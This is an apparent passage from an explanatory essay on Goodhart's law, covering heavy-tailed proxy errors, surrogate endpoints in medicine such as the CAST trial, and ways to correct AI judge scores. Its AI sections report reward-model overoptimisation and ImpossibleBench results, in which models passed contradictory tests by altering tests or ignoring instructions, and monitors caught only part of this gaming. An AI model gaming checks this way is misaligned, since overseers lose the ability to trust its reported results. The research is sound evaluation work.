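| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.06 |

Suppose a fault in the scoring gives one output in 1,000 a top score regardless of its quality. With 10 outputs, the fault rarely affects any of them. With 1,000, it affects at least one about 63% of the time, and that output is selected even if it's mediocre. Comparing 1,000 outputs therefore gives a worse result than comparing 100. An auditor who re-judged 200 random outputs would have an 82% chance of never seeing the fault.

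This is also an example of the extremal form. Among ordinary scores, the expected true value is half the score, but for an output that scores 10 it is 0, because nearly every score that high comes from the fault. Someone who learned the halving rule from a few hundred outputs would expect that output to have a true value of 5.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential curve, which makes them rare but not negligible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true values, the effect can be strong enough that, among the top scores, a higher score tends to go with a lower true value.

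*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about the average true value of outputs that score above a threshold, assuming the errors are independent of the true values. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have sufficiently lighter tails, this average returns to the average of all outputs as the threshold rises, so in the limit selection is no better than picking at random. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the average instead grows without bound.

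This happens because an output can get a very high score either by being good and having a moderately large error, or by being ordinary and having an enormous error. If errors are normally distributed, enormous ones are so rare that the first explanation is more likely. If errors are heavy-tailed, an enormous error is more likely than an excellent output, and increasingly so as the score rises. The scoring fault in the table is milder because it always adds the same 10 points. Once there are several faulty outputs to choose from, the best of them is usually selected, so the expected true value starts to rise again.

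Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on training. Developers often train a language model to score well according to a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, they penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. A model could give its usual answers almost all the time and very occasionally give one that the reward model overrates enormously. Its average score could then be arbitrarily high, even though its behaviour had hardly changed and its answers were no better than before.

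Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two existing reward models and mostly didn't find them. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha, one of the two, gave to 16,000 pieces of text written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. A deliberate search for overrated text found some that scored modestly higher, but Llama would almost never write it. These results are reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors could have different tails from the scores, and that future reward models may behave differently. They also think that the independence assumption behind their more optimistic results fails in practice.

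### Scores that rise while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) applied increasing optimisation pressure to answers using proxy reward models, and tracked a separate "gold" score that stood for true quality. As Kwa and colleagues summarise the result, too much optimisation against the proxy made true performance decline, an effect that became known as overoptimisation.

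Independent normal errors can't explain such a decline, because under that model the winner's true value still rises, but more slowly than its score. There must be another cause, such as a proxy that rewards features that stop correlating with quality at the extremes. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better.

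The gold score was also the output of a reward model, so the experiment measured how far the scores of two models diverged. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models that could deliberately manipulate the proxy. The curves are now four years old and describe much weaker systems than today's, so they are not a reliable guide to how much optimisation a current reward model can withstand.

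More recent work doesn't rely on a single curve. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops the theory without assuming that errors are independent of true value. For answers that are either right or wrong, Iyengar shows that as the number of attempts grows, the chance that the top-scoring answer is right approaches the share of right answers in the highest band of scores.

The share of top-scoring answers that are right can be higher or lower than the share among answers with good scores in general. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 answers score 8 or 9, and 85 of them are right. Another 10 answers score 10, and 5 of those are right. Someone who picks at random from all 110 will be right 82% of the time, while someone who always takes the highest of a large number of scores will be right 50% of the time. An auditor who wants to know whether best-of-*N* sampling is safe therefore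 has to re-judge the top-scoring answers, because a random sample will contain few of them.

Iyengar found that choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score, which combines the verdicts of several judges and reward models, helped on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. On MATH-500, the chosen answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for an answer picked at random from those a judge had accepted. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than relying on a single call to a judge (46% to 49%).

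### When selecting on a proxy is still worthwhile

An accepted answer can be much more likely to be correct than an unselected one and still probably be wrong. When a model is right once in 1,000 attempts and the oracle accepts 1% of wrong answers, only 9% of accepted answers are correct. Someone with a slower but better check would then have to examine about 11 answers to find a correct one, instead of 1,000. Such an oracle would be extremely useful to a chemist with a reliable laboratory test, but dangerous for a programmer who installs accepted code without checking it further.

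Without a second check, submitting an accepted answer is worthwhile on average if the loss from a wrong answer, divided by the gain from a right one, is less than *p* / ((1 − *p*)*f*). With a false accept rate of 1%, this limit is 25 for a model that is right 20% of the time, about 1 for a model that is right 1% of the time, and 0.1 for one that is right 0.1% of the time. In the last case, submitting is worthwhile only if the gain from a right answer is at least ten times the loss from a wrong one.

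Selection is also safe when the oracle has no false accepts, as with a sound proof checker and the right formal statement.

Improving the oracle also helps. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a model judge chooses better among long sequences of actions by AI agents when it uses a finer scale, judges each sequence repeatedly and scores separate criteria. Iyengar found that repeated judging on MATH-500 mostly repeated the same mistakes, which is a reason to test this approach again in each new setting.

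Knowing which scores are plausible can also help. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the score prevents the catastrophic case in training. In the example of the scoring fault, a cap of 5 wouldn't be enough, because the faulty outputs would still tie for first place. But if the program is working properly, fewer than one in a million outputs should score above 7. Someone who compares 1,000 outputs and discards any that score above 7 gets an expected true value of about 2.2, close to the 2.29 available without the fault. They don't need to know what the fault is, but they do need to know how scores are distributed when the program is working properly.

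## What happens when people or systems act on the measure

A doctor who selects patients with normal temperatures will find mostly people without an infection. Selecting them changes nobody's temperature or health, so the thermometer remains as good a guide to infection as before. If the doctor instead gives every patient paracetamol, the readings fall but the infections remain, and a normal reading becomes much weaker evidence that a patient has no infection.

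When people or systems act on a proxy, they can change its relation to the target property, because an action may change the proxy without changing the target. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. Selecting outputs by their scores does not change that relation. In the adversarial form, the people or systems being measured exploit the gap between the proxy and the target for their own purposes.

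### Where someone can intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three points at which an intervention can do this, and the fever example contains two of them. An infection raises the patient's temperature, which raises the thermometer reading. Cooling the thermometer changes only the reading, just as altering pupils' grades changes only the grades. Paracetamol acts one step earlier, lowering the temperature but not treating the infection. An antibiotic that clears the infection also lowers the temperature and the reading, so some actions improve the proxy by improving the underlying condition.

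The third possibility is to act on a shared cause of the proxy and the target. Suppose pupils who sleep well do better at both mathematics and reading, so that a mathematics test also predicts reading. A school that gets every pupil to sleep well may raise both. But pupils then no longer differ in how well they sleep, so the mathematics score predicts reading less well than it did. The causal form can therefore make a measure less predictive even when the action was a good idea.

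Acting on a measure can make it inaccurate even when nobody has misunderstood anything. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a correct model of wind speeds. If a company builds many windmills where the model predicts strong wind, the windmills slow the wind and the predictions become wrong. An auditor who had compared the model with measurements before construction would have found it accurate.

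### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Medical researchers use laboratory measurements and physical signs, called surrogate endpoints, as proxies for outcomes patients care about, such as survival. One famous failure was the use of abnormal heartbeats as a proxy for the risk of death. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that ventricular arrhythmias, rhythm disturbances in the heart's main pumping chambers, are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed these arrhythmias effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States, although nobody had yet tested whether they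 helped people live longer.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial did so with patients who had recently had a heart attack. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes the design. Twenty-seven centres began enrolling in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400 patients. Each patient first tried the drugs openly, and only those whose arrhythmias responded went on to the main trial. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which.

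In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals after an average of 10 months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% with the drugs and 3.5% with the placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Moricizine stayed in the trial longer, but Fleming and DeMets report that it also increased the risk of death.

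Every patient in the main trial had already responded to treatment, so a failure to suppress arrhythmias couldn't explain the extra deaths. An auditor who re-read the heart recordings would presumably have confirmed that the abnormal beats had become rarer. Yet most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia. The drugs had reduced the beats that doctors were counting and apparently made fatal arrhythmias more common. When the final results appeared, the researchers still didn't know how the drugs did this.

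Other heart drugs have had similar effects. Fleming and DeMets cite a combined analysis of six trials of quinidine, which doctors gave to keep the heart in a normal rhythm after treatment for another kind of arrhythmia. After a year, 50% of patients on quinidine still had a normal rhythm, compared with 25% of the others. But 2.9% of the quinidine patients had died, compared with 0.8% of those not taking it.

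### Why a correlate is not enough

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug for arrhythmias needs to know what happens to a patient when the drug changes the number of abnormal beats. Suppressing arrhythmias seemed reasonable because they predicted death, but that correlation came from comparing patients who had different numbers of abnormal beats. According to Fleming and DeMets, a treatment's effect on the surrogate, here the number of abnormal beats, has to predict its effect on the outcome.

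In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a surrogate that could replace the outcome in a trial. The surrogate has to be informative about the outcome, and it has to capture the treatment's whole effect. The second requirement means that among patients with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment and those who didn't have the same chances. In symbols,

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

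where *T* is the true outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment. Once we know *S*, learning *Z* tells us nothing more about *T*. The heart drugs violated this condition, since patients who took them had fewer abnormal beats and were still more likely to die.

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) discusses adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Suppose every bowel cancer starts as an adenoma, but only some are of a dangerous kind. A trial might go like this, with invented figures.

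| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with an adenoma | 400 | 200 |
| People with a dangerous adenoma | 40 | 60 |
| People who develop cancer | 20 | 30 |

The treatment halves the number of people with adenomas but increases the number of cancers by half. In both groups, only people with adenomas get cancer, so having one is a warning sign. But someone with an adenoma has a 5% chance of developing cancer without the treatment and a 15% chance with it. Prentice's condition requires these two figures to be equal.

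Even if a surrogate correlates perfectly with risk within both the treated and untreated groups, a treatment that lowers the surrogate can still raise risk. Suppose a patient's risk score equals the surrogate without treatment and 1.5 times the surrogate with it. If the treatment lowers the average surrogate from 10 to 8, the average risk score rises from 10 to 12.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reports three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggested for judging the risk of the paradox.

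1. *Might the treatment harm patients directly, by a path that doesn't go through the surrogate?* The heart drugs probably did.
2. *Might something else cause both the surrogate and the outcome?* If a damaged heart produces abnormal beats and also kills, removing the beats leaves the damage.
3. *Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those for whom it matters?* A drug could lower blood pressure in 60 people who were in no danger from it and raise it in 20 who were. The average would fall and more people might die.

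If the answer to all three is "probably not", a researcher can be more confident in the surrogate. But the answers depend on what the researcher knows. Many doctors who prescribed encainide before 1989 would presumably have answered "probably not" to the first question.

A surrogate can also make a treatment look worse than it is. Fleming and DeMets point out that a drug may help patients through a mechanism the surrogate doesn't reflect, so a trial that measures only the surrogate would miss that benefit.

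Checking Prentice's criteria requires a trial that measures both the surrogate and the outcome, which is the kind of trial the surrogate was meant to avoid. Even meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee that the surrogate is valid, because the statistical model behind them leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes.

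### Evidence from many trials

Researchers can instead look at earlier trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Each trial gives an estimate of the treatment's effect on each. If the two effects are correlated across many trials, researchers can use the effect on the surrogate in a new trial to predict the effect on the outcome.

This can work even when a treatment has side effects that the surrogate misses. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that whether it does depends on how the side effects vary. Suppose each point of improvement in a surrogate prevents 2 deaths per 1,000 patients, but every drug of a certain kind also causes 3 deaths per 1,000 through side effects. Drugs that improve the surrogate by 1, 2 and 3 points will change the number of deaths per 1,000 by +1, −1 and −3. The surrogate makes all three drugs look better than they are, but someone who has seen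 the three trials can predict a fourth such drug's effect on deaths from its effect on the surrogate. If side effects instead cause 2 deaths per 1,000 for every point of improvement, none of the drugs changes the number of deaths, and a better surrogate value is no reason to prefer one of them.

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* warns that researchers seldom have enough trials to use this method routinely, and that differences between trials can make the predictions very uncertain. The method also assumes that the new treatment works like the old ones.

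Cholesterol shows how much that assumption matters. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 randomised trials of diets, hormones and several kinds of drug. The treatments lowered cholesterol by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths by 1%. A later Scandinavian trial found that simvastatin, a statin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, and many doctors expected it to protect women's hearts, but a large randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events.

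Lower cholesterol has been a good sign when a statin produced it but a misleading one when hormones did. Researchers therefore have to validate a surrogate separately for each kind of treatment.

### When the outcome takes years

Blood pressure has been reliable in this limited sense. Fleming and DeMets describe a large early trial in which a treatment programme that began with diuretics, which make the body lose water and salt, reduced total deaths by 17% among people with mildly raised blood pressure. A later trial with older patients confirmed that low-dose diuretics improved survival and prevented heart attacks and strokes. They therefore accept blood pressure as an apparently reliable surrogate in trials of these drugs, but warn that it could mislead researchers about a new type of drug.

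The case for using surrogates is largely practical. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that trials that wait for outcomes need more patients, time and money. Fleming and DeMets estimate that a trial of whether finasteride prevents deaths or symptoms from prostate cancer could need more than 50,000 men. Counting cancers found by biopsy, rather than deaths or symptoms, cut the number to about a third. But about 30% of men over 50 have prostate cancer without symptoms and fewer than 3% die of it, so a drug could prevent many positive biopsies without saving anyone.

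Waiting for a trial can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new drug will either prevent or cause 1,000 deaths a year, and a trial that settles the question will take five years. Approving the drug now, based on a surrogate, saves lives on average if the surrogate is right more than half the time. But this holds only if someone still runs the trial and doctors stop prescribing the drug if it shows that the drug causes deaths.

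The Food and Drug Administration took roughly this approach with flosequinan, a heart failure drug that improved patients' ability to exercise. The agency approved it for people whom other drugs didn't help, on condition that a trial also measured deaths. The trial found that the drug increased deaths by 43%, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The safeguard worked, although some patients had taken the drug before then. Being able to exercise is also valuable in itself, so a patient might reasonably accept some extra risk for it, but can only make that choice if they know about the risk.

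Fleming and DeMets would use surrogates mainly in early trials, to decide which treatments to test in larger trials that measure outcomes. They would let a surrogate replace the outcome in the final trial only in the rare cases where researchers have rigorously validated it.

### Campbell's law

Teachers, hospital managers and salespeople know what their superiors are counting, and can change what they do in response. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more others will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. He thought school tests, for example, could be good indicators of achievement under normal teaching, but would lose this value and harm the teaching if high scores became its purpose.

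Cheating is the crudest way to raise a test score. In research published in 2003, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for it in Chicago's public schools by finding classes whose scores rose unusually fast one year and fell back the next, and in which many pupils had given the same improbable run of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators had seriously cheated in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classes each year, and found that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they cheated. When the school system retested some of the suspected classes under supervision, their scores fell sharply. Classes that had improved without suspicious answers largely kept their gains when retested, so the tests could still measure learning where nobody had tampered with them.

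Most responses to a measure are harder to classify than changing an answer sheet. If a teacher drops history to spend more time on mathematics, pupils learn more mathematics and the test measures this correctly, but they learn less history, which the test doesn't cover.

Rewarding a measure can make the original problem worse. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, perhaps untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras for the money. In the story, the count of dead cobras was accurate, but a higher count no longer meant that fewer were alive.

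People can also exploit an oracle's errors without changing anything it measures. Suppose a buyer's scale reads a kilogram too heavy on damp days, and one day in ten is damp. An auditor who tests the scale on random days will find an average error of 0.1 kilograms. A supplier who knows about the fault can deliver only on damp days and make every sack a kilogram short. The buyer then loses a kilogram per sack, because the audit's average applies to random days and the supplier's delivery days are not random.

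### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Some people who pursue a measure at the expense of the goal aren't trying to deceive anyone. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes managers who forget that a measure is an imperfect proxy and treat it as the goal itself. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler named this "surrogation". For example, a manager who wants satisfied customers may come to believe that the customer survey score is their satisfaction. The term is related to surrogate endpoints only in that both involve a substitute.

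In experiments published in 2012, Choi and colleagues found that managers tended to act as if the measure were the strategy, even when the choice that did best on the measure worked against the strategy. Paying them according to the measure strengthened this tendency. But it persisted without the payments, and even when pursuing the measure cost the managers money, so greed can't be the whole explanation. Paying managers according to several measures of the strategy strengthened the tendency less than paying them according to one.

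A later study found that managers can start to treat a measure as the goal just because they see it reported, even when their pay gives it no special weight. In another experiment, managers did this less if they had helped choose the strategy. Discussing the strategy without helping to choose it didn't seem to have the same effect.

If these results carry over to ordinary workplaces, penalties for cheating will miss part of the problem, because managers who sincerely confuse the measure with the goal have no reason to think the penalties apply to them. It is hard to tell how much of the problem comes from this confusion, known as surrogation. Michael Harris and Tayler have argued that it lay behind the Wells Fargo account fraud scandal, in which the number of products each customer held replaced the strategy of building long relationships with customers. But the bank's staff also had incentives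 to sell, so self-interest could explain much of what they did.

A study of 27 managers provides some evidence on the other side. Executives had designed displays of performance figures to get the managers below them to follow the figures, and those managers believed that this improved performance. That seems plausible for someone with a routine job and a well-chosen measure. However, the study recorded the managers' opinions, which may themselves have reflected the displayed figures.

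### Tests that contradict the instructions

When Gao and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* in 2022, they thought their language models weren't yet capable enough to manipulate a proxy. In 2025, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured in *ImpossibleBench* how often models passed programming tests by disobeying their instructions.

This is hard to measure on an ordinary benchmark, because the score doesn't show how many passes are false accepts, and inspecting the programs is slow and unreliable.

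Zhong and colleagues avoided the problem by making tasks that no program should pass if it follows the instructions. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written instructions. Each task had two versions. In the "one-off" version, a test that originally expected 4 might now expect 5, although the instructions still implied 4. In the "conflicting" version, the test that expected 4 remained, and a second test expected 5 for the same input. The researchers told the models being tested that the instructions took priority, that they must not modify the tests, and that they should stop and explain if a test was faulty.

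A model that follows these instructions fails the tests, so it should score 0%. Because every pass is a false accept, the score measures only how often the model satisfied the tests without doing the task.

This works only if the altered tests are impossible to pass honestly. For 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Zhong and colleagues checked that both the original human patch and an empty patch failed the altered tests. They discarded the 8.8% of one-off alterations and 3.4% of conflicting ones that let either patch pass. They couldn't run this check on 103 contest problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, because it had no standard solutions.

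GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 3 of the 103 one-off contest problems (2.9%). Stronger models generally passed more of the impossible tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 passed fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The 54% rate on conflicting tests is probably better evidence of rule-breaking than the 76% rate on altered tests. SWE-bench's task descriptions often leave out details, so an altered test may contradict the original patch without contradicting anything the model was told. When two tests require different answers to the same question, a pass is harder to explain without rule-breaking. But one of the conflicting tasks that Zhong and colleagues print requires an error message to match two different names, and a single message could contain both. If there are more tasks like this, a few of the passes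 may not be violations.

A pass doesn't show that a model meant to deceive anyone. In one case, Zhong and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. The 54% also doesn't estimate how many ordinary passes are false, because an ordinary task has an honest solution. The researchers found violations when they read some suspicious runs on the unaltered tasks, but they don't give a reliable rate.

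The rates depended heavily on the conditions. The table shows results on the conflicting tasks.

| Change | Tasks and model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Contest problems, GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench, GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench, GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
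| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench, o3 | 49% | 12% |

These changes are too large for us to treat the rate as a fixed trait of a model. The stricter instructions nearly eliminated the violations on short contest problems but made only a modest difference on SWE-bench. The option to stop helped the two OpenAI models far more than it helped Claude Opus 4.1. The option also slightly reduced success on the unaltered tasks.

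All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released more capable ones, so the figures aren't a guide to how often current models do this. Researchers can still reuse the method, because they can alter the tests of almost any programming benchmark in the same way.

### Remedies and their costs

Hiding the tests is the most direct remedy. When Zhong and colleagues did so, the pass rate on the impossible SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero. But the models also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks, perhaps partly because some requirements appear only in SWE-bench's tests. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored their performance on the unaltered tasks. This worked best with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, whose main violation had been modifying tests, but models could still break the rules in other ways.

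A measure is harder to keep secret from people. Manheim points out that employees can work it out by watching who gets rewarded, and that managers whose own results depend on it have a reason to reveal it. People may also distrust a system that judges them by standards they can't see. And if they know neither the measure nor the goal behind it, they don't know what to work toward.

Examiners deal with this by writing new questions every year. That costs money, and one year's results are hard to compare with the next if the new questions are harder or easier. Pupils with good tutors can still learn which kinds of question tend to come up.

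Another option is to choose among known measures at random. Suppose a hospital can earn a bonus of £100,000 for short waiting times, and could spend £30,000 to make its figures look better without treating anyone sooner. If the regulator announces five measures and waits until the end of the year to draw the one that counts, the hospital would gain only £20,000 on average from that trick, so it is no longer worthwhile. But the same is true of an honest reduction in waiting times that costs £30,000. The draw favours improvements that raise several measures at once, and it discourages useful work on only one.

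Using several measures together gives some weight to things that a single measure leaves out. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science counts for nothing, and adding even a rough measure of science would be an improvement. But Manheim warns that more measures don't help if people can exploit them all in the same way. A teacher who changes answer sheets can change them in every subject. Someone also has to check each new measure for ways to game it, and staff with twenty targets may no longer know what their employer wants.

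An organisation can also put less pressure on the measure, for instance by paying a bonus for reaching a standard instead of rewarding every additional point. This can go wrong. In Manheim's example, regulators limited how many hours airline crews could work, and some airlines treated the limit as a target and scheduled their crews as close to it as they could.

The remaining approach is to check afterwards, when those measured can no longer change what they did. Chicago's supervised retests and the flosequinan trial both did this. An evaluator can also wait for the results before deciding how much each measure should count. This makes gaming riskier, but Manheim notes that it delays feedback and may look like an excuse for favouritism. He suggests announcing the procedure in advance and having an outsider make the decision.

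Checking runs afterward catches only some of the gaming. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read the records of runs that had passed impossible tasks, a large set of known violations. The models detected 86% to 89% of the violations on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where they sometimes accepted a plausible justification for a change that contradicted the task.

Suppose an auditor examines one case in 20 and notices 60% of the gaming in the cases examined. Someone who games the measure then has a 3% chance of being caught. If being caught means losing the gain and paying a penalty, gaming is profitable on average unless the penalty is more than 32 times the gain. Examining every case would lower that threshold to two-thirds of the gain, but would take the auditor 20 times as much work.

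## How to state what an evaluation does and does not show

An evaluator who knows how often an oracle errs can correct the score for those errors. If the error rates are unknown, the evaluator can publish a range instead of a single figure. Either way, whoever describes the result can still claim more than the numbers support.

### Correcting a score for known errors

Suppose 60% of a model's answers pass. Let θ be the share that are really right, *f* the false accept rate and *r* the false reject rate. Right answers pass with probability 1 − *r* and wrong ones with probability *f*, so

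pass rate = θ(1 − *r*) + (1 − θ)*f*

Solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate − *f*) / (1 − *r* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for scores from model judges. The table applies the correction to a 60% pass rate when the oracle rejects 5% of right answers.

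| False accept rate | Corrected share of right answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 30% | 46% |

At a false accept rate of 10%, the score barely changes because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Out of 100 answers, about 59 are right and 3 of those fail, while 41 are wrong and 4 of those pass. At 30%, only 46 answers are right, and 16 of the 54 wrong ones pass.

Lee and colleagues show that the uncorrected pass rate is too high when the true share of right answers is below *f*/(*f* + *r*) and too low when it is above, where *f* is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and *r* is the share of right answers it rejects. If *f* is 30% and *r* is 10%, the dividing line is 75%. Such a judge also makes models look more alike than they are. Each extra percentage point of right answers raises the pass rate by only 0.6 points, so a real lead of 10 points looks like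 a lead of 6.

The corrected figure is less certain than the original because an audit only estimates the error rates. Suppose the 60% comes from 1,000 answers, and the auditor found a false accept rate of 30% among 100 wrong answers and a false reject rate of 5% among 100 right ones. The 95% margin of error on the 60% is about 3 points. The margin on the corrected 46% is about 9 points, and scoring a million more answers would reduce it only to 8.

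In this example, the auditor would do better to ignore the oracle and use the 200 careful verdicts to judge 200 random answers directly, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points. Lee and colleagues found that for a calibrated automated judge to beat this approach, even with unlimited verdicts, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time, assuming it is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. None of the seven model judges they tried was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

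### When the correction misleads

The formula assumes that the audited error rates also apply to the outputs the evaluator is scoring. If two models share the same error rates, correcting their scores won't change which is ahead. But stronger models' mistakes can be harder to catch, as Iyengar found on HumanEval. Suppose one model passes 60% of tasks with a false accept rate of 10%, and another passes 64% with a false accept rate of 30%. If the false reject rate is 5% for both, the corrected figures are 59% and 52%, which reverses their order. Applying the first model's error rates to both would leave the wrong model ahead.

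Correcting each side of the comparison separately avoids that mistake but adds uncertainty. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two test conditions. The correction reduced it to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The study concludes that the corrected difference can't support a headline claim.

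*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator 1 − *r* − *f* is then close to zero. If a judge accepts 60% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones, the denominator is 0.1, and a one-point error in the pass rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected figure.

The formula can also return impossible values. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model wrongly called 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) similar. If it labels less than 3.2% of a larger set similar, the corrected share is negative, and the researchers set it to zero. That zero doesn't show that no pairs are similar, because three errors in 94 are compatible with a true error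 rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The researchers allow for this uncertainty in their confidence intervals, but they still assume that the model's error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs in the study.

In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judge found no defects in a batch of work by a commercial AI agent, but human reviewers then confirmed 23. No correction could have fixed the judge's result, because when every output passes, the correction formula puts the share of sound outputs at 100% or more, whatever false accept rate the evaluator enters. The study concludes that without independent human checks, a reader can't use the judge's 0% defect rate to put any limit on the true rate.

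Correcting a score can at best make it match the audit's reference standard. Lee and colleagues treat human verdicts as the truth, so their corrected score estimates how many answers people would accept.

### Combining many cheap verdicts with a few careful ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need separate error rates. The evaluator has a cheap judge score every answer and a careful judge score a random sample of them, then uses the sample to measure how far off the cheap judge is on average.

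estimate = cheap pass rate on all answers + (careful pass rate − cheap pass rate) on the sample

Suppose a model judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, it accepts 144 (72%) and a person accepts 124 (62%). The judge's acceptance rate is about 10 points higher than the person's, so the estimate is that a person would accept 60% of all 10,000 answers.

The person's verdicts alone would have given an estimate of 62%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. If the model and the person disagreed on 28 of the 200 answers, the combined estimate has a margin of about 5 points. Without the model, the person would have had to judge about 350 answers to get the same precision. The combined estimate is more precise because the model usually agrees with the person. If they disagreed often enough, it would be less precise than the person's verdicts alone.

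A refinement called PPI++ protects against a poor judge by adjusting how much its verdicts count. The estimate becomes

careful pass rate on the sample + λ × (cheap pass rate on all answers − cheap pass rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the cheap judge. The evaluator chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the example, the best value is about 0.75, which gives an estimate of 60.5%.

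Prediction-powered inference can give a wrong estimate if an auditor's verdicts come from a different set of answers than the one being evaluated. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and the auditor measures its average error on an old set in which 75% of the answers are right. The false accepts and false rejects cancel on that set, so the average error is zero. If half of the new answers are right, the judge passes 60% of them, and the method subtracts nothing and returns 60%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 50%, which is correct.

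Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason. But it is accurate in this case only because the judge's two error rates stayed the same. If the new model's mistakes are harder to catch, the correction fails. Carefully judging a random sample of the new answers would reveal the change. An evaluator who can collect such a sample should do so and use prediction-powered inference. Rogan–Gladen is the better choice for someone who has to reuse an old audit and has reason to think the error rates have not changed.

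### Runs that nobody can confirm

Sometimes an oracle reports a success, but the saved records don't show whether it happened. For example, an agent may say it changed a setting on a phone, but nobody saved the phone's final state.

Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, suggest publishing a range for such cases. They compare each completed run with a checklist based on the benchmark's own definition of success, and label it a pass if the saved evidence supports success, a fail if the evidence contradicts it, and unknown otherwise. If *P* runs pass, *U* are unknown and *N* is the total, the success rate lies in

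[*P*/*N*, (*P* + *U*)/*N*]
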